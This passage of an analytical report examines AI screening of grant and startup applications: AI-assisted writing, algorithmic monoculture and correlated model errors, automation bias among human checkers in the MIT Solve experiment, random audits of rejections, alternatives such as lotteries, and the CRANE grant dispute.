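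Such a reversal can be legitimate, because if scientists with weaker records rely more on AI, comparing different people would hide any benefit. But comparing proposals by the same scientist leaves other explanations open. A scientist may use a chatbot for a routine extension of earlier work and write a risky new proposal by hand. The routine proposal would be less distinctive and perhaps easier to fund even if the chatbot had contributed nothing. Or a scientist may use AI while revising a rejected proposal, then win funding because the new version answers the reviewers' criticisms.

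The self-comparison may also be less precise than it looks, because its 5,632 observations come from 1,783 decided NIH applications. An application with several investigators is apparently counted once for each.

It is also unclear how much the ideas changed. A chatbot could move an abstract closer to the middle of the portfolio by replacing unusual phrases with standard ones, without changing the experiment. The researchers' own 2021 abstracts could be used to check this, since each has an original and a rewritten version that describe the same project. If the rewritten versions scored as less distinctive, wording alone would explain part of the result.

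Even if AI-assisted writing caused all these differences, they would be weak evidence about AI screening, because human reviewers chose the winners. Models' preference for model-written text could strengthen the effect but isn't necessary for it. As *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) points out, an evaluator that is poor at judging quality will reward work that takes little effort to produce and fits its expectations, whoever wrote it.

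#### A wider count of funded abstracts

*LLM Signals in Funded Grants* (Naser, 2026) searched 221,425 abstracts of funded projects from late 2017 to mid-2026 for 68 words and phrases that language models overuse. The last column gives an estimate of how many abstracts from after ChatGPT's release used these words and phrases more than ordinary variation in style would explain.

| Funder | Abstracts | Markers per 100,000 words, before ChatGPT | After | Rise | Unusually marker-heavy abstracts |
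|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF | 96,020 | 275 | 417 | 52% | 4.0–8.4% |
| NIH | 80,496 | 267 | 339 | 27% | 1.4–3.7% |
| UKRI | 44,909 | 224 | 344 | 54% | 2.8–6.8% |

Naser treats the last column as a minimum for substantial AI help. The rise was largest in computing and applied technology and smallest in fields such as the humanities and geosciences. Sentence length and abstract length barely changed, so the markers did not become more common simply because people wrote more.

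In the most recent quarters, the rate has fallen well below its peak at NSF and UKRI but kept rising at NIH. Applicants may still be using AI where the rate has fallen, but newer models may use fewer of the telltale words, and applicants may have learned to delete them. The same problem could affect Qian and colleagues' estimates, which depend on the vocabulary of GPT-3.5.

NIH has said since July 2025 that it won't treat applications "substantially developed by AI" as the applicants' original work. Many grants that began in early 2026 came from applications written before that rule, so the continued rise at NIH doesn't show that people are ignoring it. Naser counted only vocabulary, and only in funded projects, so the count can't show whether the projects became more similar or whether AI helped them win.

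#### Startups

The evidence for startups is similar. *Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* (2026) reports a study by Cheng and Gao of 291,314 launches on Product Hunt. After ChatGPT's release, the share of distinctive launches fell from 25% to 16%, and the shift was stronger in categories where AI could more easily help people think of ideas. The review also describes an experiment in which people who used AI each had more ideas, but the group's ideas were more alike.

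Some of the Product Hunt decline may have occurred simply because ChatGPT gave thousands of developers something new to build on, and many of them built similar products. Most launches never receive venture money, so a more uniform pool of launches does not prove that funds' portfolios became more uniform.

### Models that learn from past winners

A model trained on past decisions has little to go on when a project is unlike anything in its data. Suppose a fund's records include 200 food-delivery startups, 20 of which succeeded, and two makers of a new kind of sensor, both of which failed. Across all its records, 2% of startups succeeded. A common way to avoid reading too much into two failures is to add some imaginary companies with the overall success rate to each group, say 50 companies with one success. The estimates are then:

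- food delivery: (20 + 1) / (200 + 50) = 8.4%
- sensors: (0 + 1) / (2 + 50) = 1.9%

If the fund requires an estimate of at least 5%, it will reject every sensor company, including any that would have been its best investment. It will then have no new sensor companies in its records, so the estimate will stay low.

Grant models can make the same mistake. The one eventual winner that "la Caixa" would have removed in its 2022 trial was unlike the projects it usually funds, though a single case can't establish a pattern.

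#### Data-driven venture investors

The best evidence is *Data-driven Investors* (Bonelli, 2023), a study of venture firms that adopted machine learning and similar tools to screen startups. It dates from November 2022, the month ChatGPT was released, so almost all its evidence is from before investors had modern language models.

Bonelli measured how closely each startup's business description matched those of startups in the same industry that venture firms had already backed. After adopting the tools, firms shifted their investments towards businesses more like those backed before. Within that group, they became better at picking companies that survived and raised more money. But they became less likely to back companies that went public or obtained highly cited patents, according to HEC Paris' *How AI Skews VC Funding Away From Breakthroughs*.

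That can be a bad trade for a venture fund. In the CFA Institute's example of 100 investments of $1 million each, turning ten of the failures into companies that return 1.8 times the money would add $18 million, but losing the one company that returns 50 times its investment would cost $50 million.

Firms that adopt such tools may already have been turning cautious, so Bonelli looked for an outside event that pushed some firms to automate. The launch of Amazon's cloud computing service made software and web companies much cheaper to start, so firms that invested in those industries had more startups to consider and more reason to automate. The results suggested that automation caused the shift. This is better evidence than a before-and-after comparison, but cheaper computing may also have changed what kinds of companies people founded, which would make the tools' effect harder to isolate.

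Mazet Sonilhac, in *Looking at venture capitalists in the rearview mirror*, raises the possibility that entrepreneurs will respond by starting more companies that resemble past ones. Even investors who do not use the tools would then have a less varied pool of applicants.

By contrast, Crumling (2024) found that venture firms became more likely to invest in places with little history of venture capital after they adopted data technologies. ECGI's *Breaking network barriers in the era of data driven venture capitalists* explains that the tools track signals such as hiring and website traffic, so investors depend less on introductions.

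The two findings are compatible, because a firm's portfolio could become more geographically varied while the companies in it pursue more similar ideas. For example, a food-delivery company in a small city may be new to an investor's network even though its business is familiar.

#### Models that work from a prompt

General-purpose models such as the one in DealsFlow do not learn from a fund's past decisions. They follow written criteria, although their training data includes a great deal about companies and research that succeeded. It is less clear that they penalise unfamiliar projects, but they seem poor at recognising novelty.

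*Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026) tested how well six models judged whether research ideas were new. Small changes to the prompt changed their accuracy a lot, and more elaborate systems built for the task were not necessarily better. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) found that models rated most ideas in the upper middle of the scale, while experts rated weak ones harshly. The models also rated AI-generated ideas as more novel than human ones.

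A model that finds nearly everything acceptable may not single out unusual projects for rejection. But if a funder takes only the top fifth of its ranking, an original proposal also needs someone to recognise its originality. UKRI could examine this in its planned trial on past proposals by checking whether the proposals the AI system would reject are more or less distinctive than those reviewers rejected.

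### Many funders using one model

Suppose a strong applicant applies to ten funders, each of which has a 50% chance of wrongly rejecting the application. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject it is 0.5¹⁰, or about one in 1,000. If all ten use the same model with the same instructions and reach the same decision, that chance rises to 50%.

| How the ten funders decide | Chance that all ten reject | Shut out, per 1,000 strong applicants |
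|---|---|---|
| Ten independent judgements | 0.1% | 1 |
| Five independent judgements, five funders sharing a model | 1.6% | 16 |
| Two unrelated models, five funders using each | 25% | 250 |
| One shared model | 50% | 500 |

The average applicant receives five wrong rejections in every row, and sharing a model changes only how those rejections are distributed. When judgements are independent, almost every applicant gets at least one acceptance. With one shared model, half the applicants get ten acceptances and the other half get none.

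This matters most for startups, which can approach dozens of investors and may need only one to say yes. A scientist often has one or two suitable funders. If two funders use the same model, the chance that both reject a proposal rises from 25% to 50%, a serious increase but much smaller than with ten funders.

Venture firms may also be more likely to share a model. DealsFlow, DIALECTIC and Freigeist's search tool all ran on OpenAI models when researchers tested them, though each used a different one. "la Caixa", by contrast, trained its own models on its reviewers' scores. Hellmann, Gansäuer and colleagues (2026) interviewed people in venture capital and found that humans still make the final decision to invest. A shared model would therefore mostly affect which startups those people see.

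#### When a better model leads to worse choices

Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that it can lower the overall quality of decisions, even when the algorithm is more accurate than each decision-maker's own judgement.

Their model has two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates itself, with random errors, or use a shared algorithm that makes fewer errors. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

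The same reasoning applies to two funds choosing among three startups worth $10 million, $5 million and nothing. Suppose each fund's own ranking puts the best startup first 57% of the time and the algorithm's ranking does so 59% of the time. The table gives the average value of each fund's pick under the Mallows model, in which a ranking is less likely the more pairs it puts in the wrong order.

| Who uses the algorithm | Fund A's average pick | Fund B's average pick |
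|---|---|---|
| Neither | $6.21 million | $6.21 million |
| Fund A only | $6.36 million | $6.15 million |
| Both | $6.17 million | $6.17 million |

Fund A gains by adopting the algorithm if Fund B has not. Once Fund A has it, Fund B gains slightly by adopting it too. Both funds then do worse than when each used its own rankings, but neither can do better by switching back alone.

The loss comes from the fund that chooses second. If both funds use the same ranking, that fund always gets the algorithm's second choice, whereas with separate rankings its own first choice is still available more than half the time.

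Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, however accurate human evaluators are, there is a more accurate algorithm that two competing firms would both adopt even though doing so leaves them jointly worse off. The proof assumes that when two equally accurate rankings disagree about first place, the top choice in either is worth more on average than the second choice. It also assumes that a firm does better when its competitor chooses less accurately.

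The loss in the example is under 1%, and it disappears if the algorithm is good enough. A perfect algorithm would give the two funds an average of $7.5 million each. The result is a warning about algorithms that are only slightly better than people. Assuming even that much accuracy is optimistic for grant screening, because the small models in the British tests were somewhat worse than a single reviewer.

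#### Do different models make different mistakes?

Funders could avoid a monoculture by choosing different models, but only if those models make mistakes on different applications. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

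Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate 60 résumés for 30 jobs. They then simulated 20 firms that used various models to fill the same job, with each firm interviewing its top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the firms had chosen at random. Some of these rejections were presumably correct because the applicants were unsuitable.

*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) came close to recreating the ten-funder example. Ten models from different companies each chose between two job candidates, so each rejected about half. All ten rejected a given candidate in 17.3% of cases, far more than the 0.1% expected if they chose independently at random, but well below the 50% expected if they always agreed.

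The same models had agreed on only 5.6% of rejections before post-training, the later stage of training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant. Part of the increase came from the models getting better at matching candidates' skills to the job. But post-training also made them less willing to choose older applicants. The share of applicants whom all ten models rejected ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across groups defined by race, gender and age.

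Running one model several times adds even less variety. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) had ten copies of a model make forecasts together. If the errors of *N* forecasters have an average correlation of *ρ*, the group is equivalent to about *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*) independent forecasters. The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.68, so the ten were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. The group was right 67.6% of the time, slightly less often than one copy alone.

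How alarming these figures are depends on what they are compared with. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) argues that any measure of excess agreement depends on how independent models are assumed to behave and on which models and questions are included. If ten models all reject an incoherent proposal, their agreement is not a problem. Some wrong answers on a test are also more tempting than others, so 33% is probably too low a benchmark for how often two models that are both wrong would independently choose the same answer.

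#### Evidence from real applicants

The closest real-world evidence comes from hiring software that does not use language models. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) draws on records of about four million job applications to 156 employers that all used pymetrics, a company that scores applicants on online games. Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4% got a negative recommendation for all ten, more than expected by chance.

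The company used 555 different scoring models for 1,746 positions, and that variety helped. When the researchers ran a sample of 939 applicants through 495 of these models, everyone passed at least 52. But an applicant who chose realistic jobs would have needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent. Funders that give one language model different criteria might similarly get decisions that vary less than separate judgements would, but more than a single shared score would allow.

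When a shared model concentrates rejections on some applicants, those who get through can benefit. In a simulated job market, Kim and colleagues found that people hired by firms with a shared model got jobs they liked better because they could choose among several offers. Founders favoured by a shared model could likewise use competing offers to negotiate with investors. Firms in the simulation also hired best when they used the latest models, even though those models' errors were correlated, so accuracy can matter more than variety.

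If other venture funds all overlook the same good companies, a fund has a financial reason to choose differently, because it could invest in those companies cheaply. Grant funders have no such incentive, and a scientist they all reject has no similar investor to turn to.

### People herd too

Human reviewers and investors already favour familiar work. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) cites evidence that novel proposals receive lower ratings. Reviewers may worry too much about feasibility or misunderstand ideas outside their expertise. In Japan, competitive grants led to more novel research than routine internal funding, but only for high-status scientists.

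Past funding also attracts more funding. *AI exposes what grant review really measures* (Trattner and LaRosa, 2026) describes a Dutch study of early-career researchers whose review scores fell just above or below a funding line. Over the next eight years, those just above the line received more than twice as much further funding as those just below it, partly because those below applied less often. Trattner and LaRosa expect panels to give even more weight to preliminary data and past projects as AI makes good prose less informative. That could narrow funding even if no funder used AI for screening.

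Chicago Booth's *How Startup Investors Could Back More Winners* describes a study by Davenport, who found that venture investors relied too heavily on founders' backgrounds, such as where they had studied. Davenport calculated that avoidable bad investments cost $900 million in returns on $9 billion invested. Machine learning could have helped screen out these investments, which fits Bonelli's finding that data-driven firms get better at avoiding failures.

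So a funder cannot assume that its current process protects unusual ideas. They might even fare better under a model if the reviewers it replaced were very conservative. Human reviewers do, however, disagree with one another more. Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed an experiment that sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies, and found that the pattern of rejections was consistent with the companies deciding independently. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the experimenters had made the applicants about equally appealing, which left employers little to agree on.

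In Britain, two reviewers' scores for the same grant proposal correlated at only 0.24. This disagreement makes any single decision unreliable, but it gives an unusual project a real chance of doing better with another funder. It also helps applicants who try the same funder again, since they will probably get different reviewers the following year. If the funder screens with a model it has not changed, a resubmitted proposal will get much the same score.

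## How people check the model's rejections

Some funders have people review a model's rejections before they become final. At "la Caixa", two people reversed 38% of the model's flags in 2025. It is hard to judge how well this check works without knowing how many of the flagged proposals they would have passed if they had not seen the flags. An experiment at MIT Solve measured how much seeing a model's judgment changes reviewers' decisions.

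### The MIT Solve experiment

Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, randomly selected 48 of the 531 applications to MIT Solve's 2024 competition on health equity. They recruited 228 people to decide which applications should go on to outside judges. Seventy-two of the recruits were MIT Solve staff, judges or affiliates, and the other 156 were mostly students with no special knowledge of the field.

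GPT-4 assessed each application on the five criteria that MIT Solve's staff use. Three are fairly factual: whether a prototype exists, whether the project addresses the competition's question, and whether it depends on technology. The other two are matters of opinion: whether the application is complete and understandable, and whether it is good enough to deserve a judge's time. The researchers set a high pass mark because MIT Solve wanted to remove more than half of the applications. The model passed 20 and failed 28.

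Each screener worked under two of three conditions, in random order: no recommendation, the model's verdict on each criterion, or those verdicts with written reasons. Screeners always had the full application and a timer that counted down from two and a half minutes. They could also open an AI-written summary, even when they got no recommendation.

The table shows how many applications the screeners passed, over 3,002 decisions.

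| Model's verdict | No recommendation | Verdict only | Verdict with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Fail on a factual criterion | 41% | 18% | 21% |
| Fail on a matter of opinion | 76% | 56% | 45% |
| All applications | 68% | 62% | 57% |

Across both kinds of failure, screeners who saw no recommendation passed 62% of the applications that the model had failed. Those who saw the model's verdict passed 40%, and those who also saw its reasons passed 35%. So people do overrule the model, but showing them its verdict reduced their disagreements with it by more than a third.

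The written reasons made a clear difference only on matters of opinion. A screener can check an application for evidence of a prototype, but no fact settles whether a project deserves a judge's time, so a fluent paragraph may be enough to persuade them.

Expertise did little to stop people from following the model's rejections. In an interview for Foster School of Business' *AI in the Driver's Seat?*, Boussioux said that experts examined the model's suggestions more critically. The results support this for the model's passes. When the model passed an application and gave reasons, this raised the experts' pass rate by only three percentage points, compared with 16 for non-experts. But when the model failed an application on a matter of opinion and gave reasons, the pass rate dropped by 27 points for experts and 34 for non-experts, a difference that could be due to chance.

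#### Whether the advice helped

Following the model more often helps if the model is right. To check, Lane and colleagues had MIT Solve judges separately rate the 48 applications on four qualities, such as feasibility and impact. The applications that unaided screeners passed scored an average of 0.19 points higher across the four qualities than those they failed. The gap was 0.36 points for screeners who saw only the model's verdict and 0.33 for those who also saw its reasons. The model's advice therefore seems to have helped screeners separate better applications from worse ones, but showing its reasons did not help further.

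Later versions of the study describe the results somewhat differently. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports in its abstract that verdicts with and without reasons both beat unaided screening, but warns that reasons may increase rejections of unconventional projects with high potential. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports that, in the newest version, only the bare verdicts improved decisions, while reasons substantially increased the number of projects that screeners rejected against the view of an expert panel. In all three versions, reasons made screeners more likely to follow the advice but did not improve decisions more than the bare verdict did.

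The sizes of these effects are less certain than the paper suggests. Only 17 applications failed on a matter of opinion, and about 60 people judged each one. The paper's margins of error are about what they would be if all those decisions were unrelated, so they are probably too narrow. The model was also a 2024 version of GPT-4 with a strict prompt. The advice did not save time, since average decision times differed by at most about two seconds.

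### Why reasons increase compliance

GPT-4 wrote its reasoning and then its percentage score in a single response, and was instructed to pass only applications that clearly met the criterion. Such reasoning can sound well founded even when the model has misread the application. The later abstract reports that screeners followed the model more when its reasons were persuasive and consistent across the criteria. But consistency is weak evidence that the reasons are correct, because one model wrote them all and could have repeated the same mistake.

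Reading an explanation may also replace checking. In an eye-tracking study, *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), explanations drew people's attention away from the shift plan they were supposed to judge. But people did not accept the advice significantly more often, so checking less does not always lead people to comply more.

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Kozuch Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested how a model's explanations affect people's answers to questions with known answers. They showed 320 people GPT-4o's predictions and asked them to predict whether a student had passed a course or whether someone earned above a certain income. Some participants also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Explanations made people follow the model more, whether it was right or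 wrong, and did not significantly change their accuracy.

Explanations may be more useful to people who know enough to test them. DHInsights describes a study in which physicians were no more accurate with explanations but had a better sense of when they were right. A specialist reviewing a proposal in their own field might benefit in the same way, but a staff member sorting hundreds of proposals from every field probably would not.

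Lane and colleagues also suggest that screeners who engaged more deeply, measured by mouse clicks, were more likely to overrule the model's factual failures, but their figures do not quite show this. In every condition, screeners who clicked more passed fewer proposals, and the written reasons weakened that link without reversing it. Screeners also chose how much to click, so some may have decided to overrule the model first and then clicked more to find evidence for that decision.

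### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendation even when other evidence contradicts it. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) gives an example from aviation. In a simulated engine fire, an automated checklist wrongly recommended shutting down the engine that was not burning, and 75% of pilots did so. With a traditional checklist, 25% made that mistake.

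Automation bias can lead people to act on a wrong recommendation or to miss a problem because the machine gave no warning. In screening, a checker might reject a good proposal because the model flagged it, or approve one with an impossible budget because the model didn't flag the problem.

Researchers disagree about why people accept the model's rejections too readily. Some think people are saving effort by accepting the recommendation instead of looking for evidence. If so, they need more time and an easier way to find the relevant passage. Others think people trust the model more than its record justifies, in which case they need to see how often it has been wrong.

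#### What is wrong with it

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish a weak form of the bias from a strong one. In the weak form, a checker confirms a rejection without opening the proposal, which the researchers regard as negligence. In the strong form, a checker reads the proposal, sees that it contradicts the model's criticism, and rejects it anyway, assuming the model must be right. The researchers argue that this checker has given up their own judgement, despite having a duty to exercise it when the stakes are high.

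They also exclude mistakes caused by an unreasonable workload. If a funder gives someone four hours to confirm 500 rejections, or about 29 seconds each, the funder is at fault for the mistakes.

Himmelreich (2026), in *Humans Out of the Loop*, takes nearly the opposite position. He argues that people are bad at overseeing AI because they mistake difficult cases for easy ones, and so ignore its advice when they most need it. He thinks people who recognise this weakness should commit in advance to following the machine. A known bias called algorithm aversion also leads people to stop using a system after seeing it make a mistake, even though it does better than they do.

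Himmelreich's argument depends on how accurate the model is. It has some force for eligibility checks, which models do fairly well. It is much weaker for scientific merit, since the best model in the British tests agreed with reviewers somewhat less than another reviewer would have. Deferring to that model would mean relying on the less reliable assessment. If models become clearly better than reviewers at judging proposals, the objection to strong automation bias will depend mainly on whether applicants are owed a person's judgement.

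#### Why better models are harder to check

People can become worse at checking a model as it becomes more accurate. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) cites research in which people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes related work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who found that motivating people to check AI can become harder and more expensive as its mistakes become rarer.

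If 5% of a model's rejections are wrong, a careful checker reads 20 rejected proposals on average to find each mistake, or 100 if 1% are wrong. Someone who confirmed every rejection without reading the proposals would be right 95% of the time in the first case and 99% in the second, so a funder cannot identify careless checkers from their overall accuracy.

Human checks may still work, since a funder controls the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the bias seems to vary with all three.

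### When the person should judge

A funder can arrange human checks in at least four ways. The table shows the estimated work for 1,000 applications, based on the MIT Solve results. At those rates, the model rejects about 580, and a person who has not seen its verdict disagrees with it on about 460.

| Arrangement | Human readings | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The person sees the verdict, then judges | 1,000 | People drop objections they would otherwise have raised |
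| The person judges, then sees the verdict | 1,000, plus a second look at 460 | People may abandon a correct first judgement |
| The person reviews only the rejections | 580 | Nobody checks what the model passed |
| A second person reviews only the disagreements | 1,460 | Nobody rechecks what the model and the first person both rejected |

#### Before or after the verdict

Several MIT Solve screeners said in interviews that they would have liked to form an opinion before seeing the model's. Working in that order takes more time, but it gives the funder a record of each screener's independent judgement. The funder needs this record to count how often screeners replace a correct first judgement with the model's wrong one, a measure described in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology.

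#### Only the rejections

Reviewing only the model's rejections suits venture funds, because partners have several more chances to turn down a weak company that the model passes but would otherwise never meet one it rejects. It also suits grant funders that use a model only for triage, since outside reviewers read everything that passes.

The weakness is that a checker who receives only rejections knows what the model decided on each application, even if the funder hides the model's score and reasons. The funder could mix in some applications that the model passed, without saying which. If it added 290 of them to the 580 rejections, one application in three would be a pass, and checkers would read 870 applications, still fewer than the full set.

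#### Only the disagreements

Sending an application to a second person when the first disagrees with the model works only if the first has not seen the model's verdict. In the MIT Solve experiment, screeners disagreed with the model on 46% of decisions, but on only about 26% when they could see its verdict. A funder that showed screeners the verdict would need about 200 fewer second readings per 1,000 applications, but largely because people had gone along with the model.

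Even done properly, this arrangement gives no further look to applications that both the screener and the model fail. The unaided screeners and the model both failed an application in 23% of decisions, which would be about 230 of 1,000 applications. The one eventual winner that "la Caixa" would have removed in its trial was a case of this kind.

#### What to show the checker

De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues (2026), in *Innovating with Generative AI*, recommend withholding the model's reasons during screening. They also suggest having AI write the strongest case for an idea before people score it. If reasons persuade people whether or not they are right, reading that case should lead reviewers to let through more weak ideas and reject fewer good ones. That suits a venture fund better than a grant funder whose reviewers are already overloaded.

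A funder could withhold the reasons until the checker has recorded a decision, then reveal them in case the checker missed something.

### Measuring false rejections

A funder cannot know how many good applications it has rejected unless it gives some of the rejected ones a full review. The simplest way to do this is a random audit. After the model and the checkers have finished, the funder sends a random sample of the rejected applications to its usual reviewers, mixed in with the others and not marked as rejected, and counts how many score well enough to be funded. Those applicants should get the money, or at least be able to compete for it, since otherwise the funder would knowingly turn down proposals that its own reviewers preferred.

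#### How many to audit

Suppose a funder receives 1,000 proposals and rejects 400 of them at screening. If 5% of the rejections are mistakes, the chance that a random sample of *n* contains none of them is about 0.95ⁿ. For a 95% chance of catching at least one, the funder needs

0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives *n* = 59.

If full review would have funded none of the 59, the funder can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 5%. But the sample is too small to estimate the rate precisely. Three mistakes would give an estimate of 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 14%.

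This funder rejected only 400 proposals, so a sample of 213 is enough to estimate a 5% rate to within two percentage points. A very large pool would require a sample of 456. The table gives the cost of three reviews per proposal, at the $55 per review that Ding and colleagues assumed for the neutron proposals.

| Aim | Proposals | Reviews | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probably catch at least one mistake | 59 | 177 | $9,735 |
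| Estimate the rate to within two points | 213 | 639 | $35,145 |
| Review every rejected proposal | 400 | 1,200 | $66,000 |

The smaller audit costs about 15% of what the screening saved, which seems reasonable for finding out whether the screening works. The larger one costs more than half of the savings. A funder could instead audit about 60 proposals a year and combine the results over four years, if it kept the same model, prompt and cut-off.

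Audits are harder to justify for a small programme. The "la Caixa" Foundation removed 76 proposals in 2025. If four of those were mistakes, the foundation would have had to review 40 proposals for a 95% chance of catching at least one, and would have lost more than half of the savings.

#### What counts as a bad result

Whether a 5% error rate among rejected proposals is acceptable depends on what share of the other proposals win. If the funder supports 20% of the proposals it reviews in full, a 5% error rate shows that the screen removes mostly weak work. At "la Caixa", which funded 5.3% of the proposals it sent to reviewers in 2025, the same error rate would mean that the screen was hardly better than a random draw.

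The audit also allows a rough estimate of recall. Suppose the funder supports 120 of the 600 proposals that passed screening. If 5% of the 400 rejected proposals deserved funding by the same standard, the screen wrongly rejected 20, and its recall was 120/140, or 86%. Nagarajappa and colleagues argue that overall accuracy hides such losses because it weights false rejections and false passes equally, even though reviewers can still correct a false pass.

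An audit measures what reviewers would have funded, and their scores depend partly on luck. The funder can reduce the effect of luck by giving each audited proposal more reviews than usual.

#### Audits in venture capital

A venture fund is looking for much rarer mistakes. If 1% of the companies it rejects would have been large successes, it needs to audit 299 for a 95% chance of including at least one. At the average of 118 hours per deal, full due diligence on all 299 would take about 35,000 hours. A more realistic audit would give a random sample of rejected companies a first meeting and count how many the partners want to pursue. The fund could then follow the rest for several years to see which raised money elsewhere.

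### Limiting the model's power

A funder with too many applications can also leave fewer decisions to the model by using lotteries, distributed peer review or desk rejection by staff, all of which reduce the load on outside reviewers. UKRI is adopting the last two alongside AI-assisted assessment, according to *the challenges of grant assessment reform* (Salmon, 2026).

#### Lotteries

A lottery among eligible proposals cannot favour fluent writing or famous universities. It also ignores merit, so by the earlier estimates it would remove nearly twice as many of the reviewers' favourite proposals as Gemma would.

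The lottery is at least unlikely to wrongly remove the same applicant every time. An applicant with a 20% chance of removal each year has a 0.8% chance of being removed three years in a row, but an unchanged model may reject the same proposal all three times. A random audit also provides a little protection against repeated rejection, because each rejected proposal in the example above has about a 15% chance of getting a full review.

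New Zealand's Health Research Council has used a lottery to award its Explorer Grants, which support unconventional research. In *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding*, Mengyao Liu and colleagues (2020) surveyed applicants and found that 63% accepted the lottery for these grants and 25% did not. For other kinds of grant, 40% accepted it and 37% did not. Several respondents said they would support a lottery if the funder first removed ineligible proposals and funded the outstanding ones. That would be fairer to the best proposals, but someone would still have to identify them.

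Most applicants said the lottery had not changed how long they spent on their proposals. A funder that adopts a lottery should therefore expect to save its reviewers' time more than its applicants'. It may also attract more applications, because a weak proposal has the same chance in the draw as a strong one.

#### Distributed peer review

In distributed peer review, applicants must review some of the other applications, so the number of reviewers grows with the number of applicants. If individual reviews are as unreliable as those in the British calls, averaging eight of them instead of three would raise the reliability from 0.49 to 0.72. Few funders could find eight outside experts for each proposal, but if each applicant reviewed eight other proposals, every proposal could get eight reviews.

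In 2018, the European Southern Observatory had more than 160 astronomers who had applied for telescope time each review eight of one another's proposals. Their rankings agreed with those of the regular panels about as well as groups of panel members agreed with one another. The proposals were short and came from a single field, and applicants to a call open to every discipline would know much less about one another's work.

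Applicants also have a reason to mark their rivals down. This would do little for someone who reviews eight of 1,000 proposals, but it could help them a lot in a competition with 20 applicants. Confidentiality is another problem, particularly in venture capital, where founders would have to show their plans to possible competitors. Applicants who resent the extra work may also ask a chatbot to write their reviews, which would bring language models back into the decision without the funder's knowledge or control.

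#### Desk rejection by staff

MIT Solve's staff do the first screening. Two people independently assess each application and discuss it if they disagree, and this process removes about half of the applications. Staff can apply the funder's criteria consistently, and each person's blind spots affect fewer applicants than a model's would.

UKRI's trial of desk rejection began only in October 2026, so the closest evidence comes from scientific journals, whose editors reject many papers without outside review. *Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping* (Siler, Lee and Bero, 2015) followed 1,008 papers submitted to three leading medical journals. Among the rejected papers later published elsewhere, those that editors had rejected without review received fewer citations than those sent to reviewers. The editors were therefore fairly good at recognising weaker work. But the journals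 also rejected the 14 papers that became the most cited of all, 12 of them without review.

A venture fund with that record would have lost most of its returns. A grant funder could tolerate it more easily, but staff who cover many fields may be especially likely to overlook unusual proposals. Their rejections would need the same random audits as a model's. Staff should also decide before seeing any AI score, because otherwise they could end up just accepting the model's decision.

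## Who answers for a decision shaped by a model

In the summer of 2026, a British cybersecurity network called CRANE used AI to reject half of the proposals in a grant competition before anyone had read them. Academics protested, and CRANE promised to review all the applications again. The applicants had some rights under CRANE's own rules and perhaps others under the law. A startup rejected in the same way by a venture firm would have had far fewer.

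### The CRANE case

Oxford University's Department of Computer Science leads CRANE, which launched in early 2025 with £6 million from EPSRC, according to CRANE's *New UKRI-funded network to bolster UK’s cyber security research ecosystem*. EPSRC is part of UKRI, so CRANE was distributing public money for a public funder.

The call opened on 15 June and closed on 31 July. CRANE had about £580,000 to award in grants of up to £50,000, enough for 11 full-size grants. Each member could lead only one proposal, of at most 4,000 words. A person can read that many words in about 20 minutes, so reading 100 full-length proposals once would take about 33 hours, and reviewing them carefully would take longer.

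CRANE (2026) did mention AI in the call document, telling applicants that it "may use AI tools in initial assessment of proposals". It also said that reviewers would be accountable for their reviews and that an award panel would make the final ranking decisions. An applicant could reasonably have concluded that a reviewer would read every proposal, perhaps with some help from AI. The document did not include the name of a tool, a cut-off or a warning that AI alone might reject a proposal.

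On 25 September, *Times Higher Education* reported the rejections and the academics' dismay. *Science* also covered the dispute, under a headline about a UK funder's "AI triage". Much of the criticism fell on UKRI, although CRANE had run the competition. The topics on which CRANE had invited proposals included how to avoid automation bias and keep meaningful human control over work shared with AI. By 5 October, CRANE had committed to redoing the review, *Times Higher Education* reported.

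Applicants also worried about confidentiality. CRANE had promised to share proposals only with its management team and peer reviewers, and to use AI only in ways consistent with that promise. The University of Sheffield lists a later Research Professional article headlined "Funder defends data security after 'AI-based triage' row". A tool's safety depends on details such as where it runs and whether its provider can keep the text, none of which applicants had when they applied.

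CRANE had planned to announce the results by 11 September and start the projects between October and December. In early December, its *Calls and Funding* page still listed the call as closed and named no winners, though it named the projects funded through another 2026 event. Early-career researchers could ask for their own salaries, so a delay may have put some of their jobs at risk.

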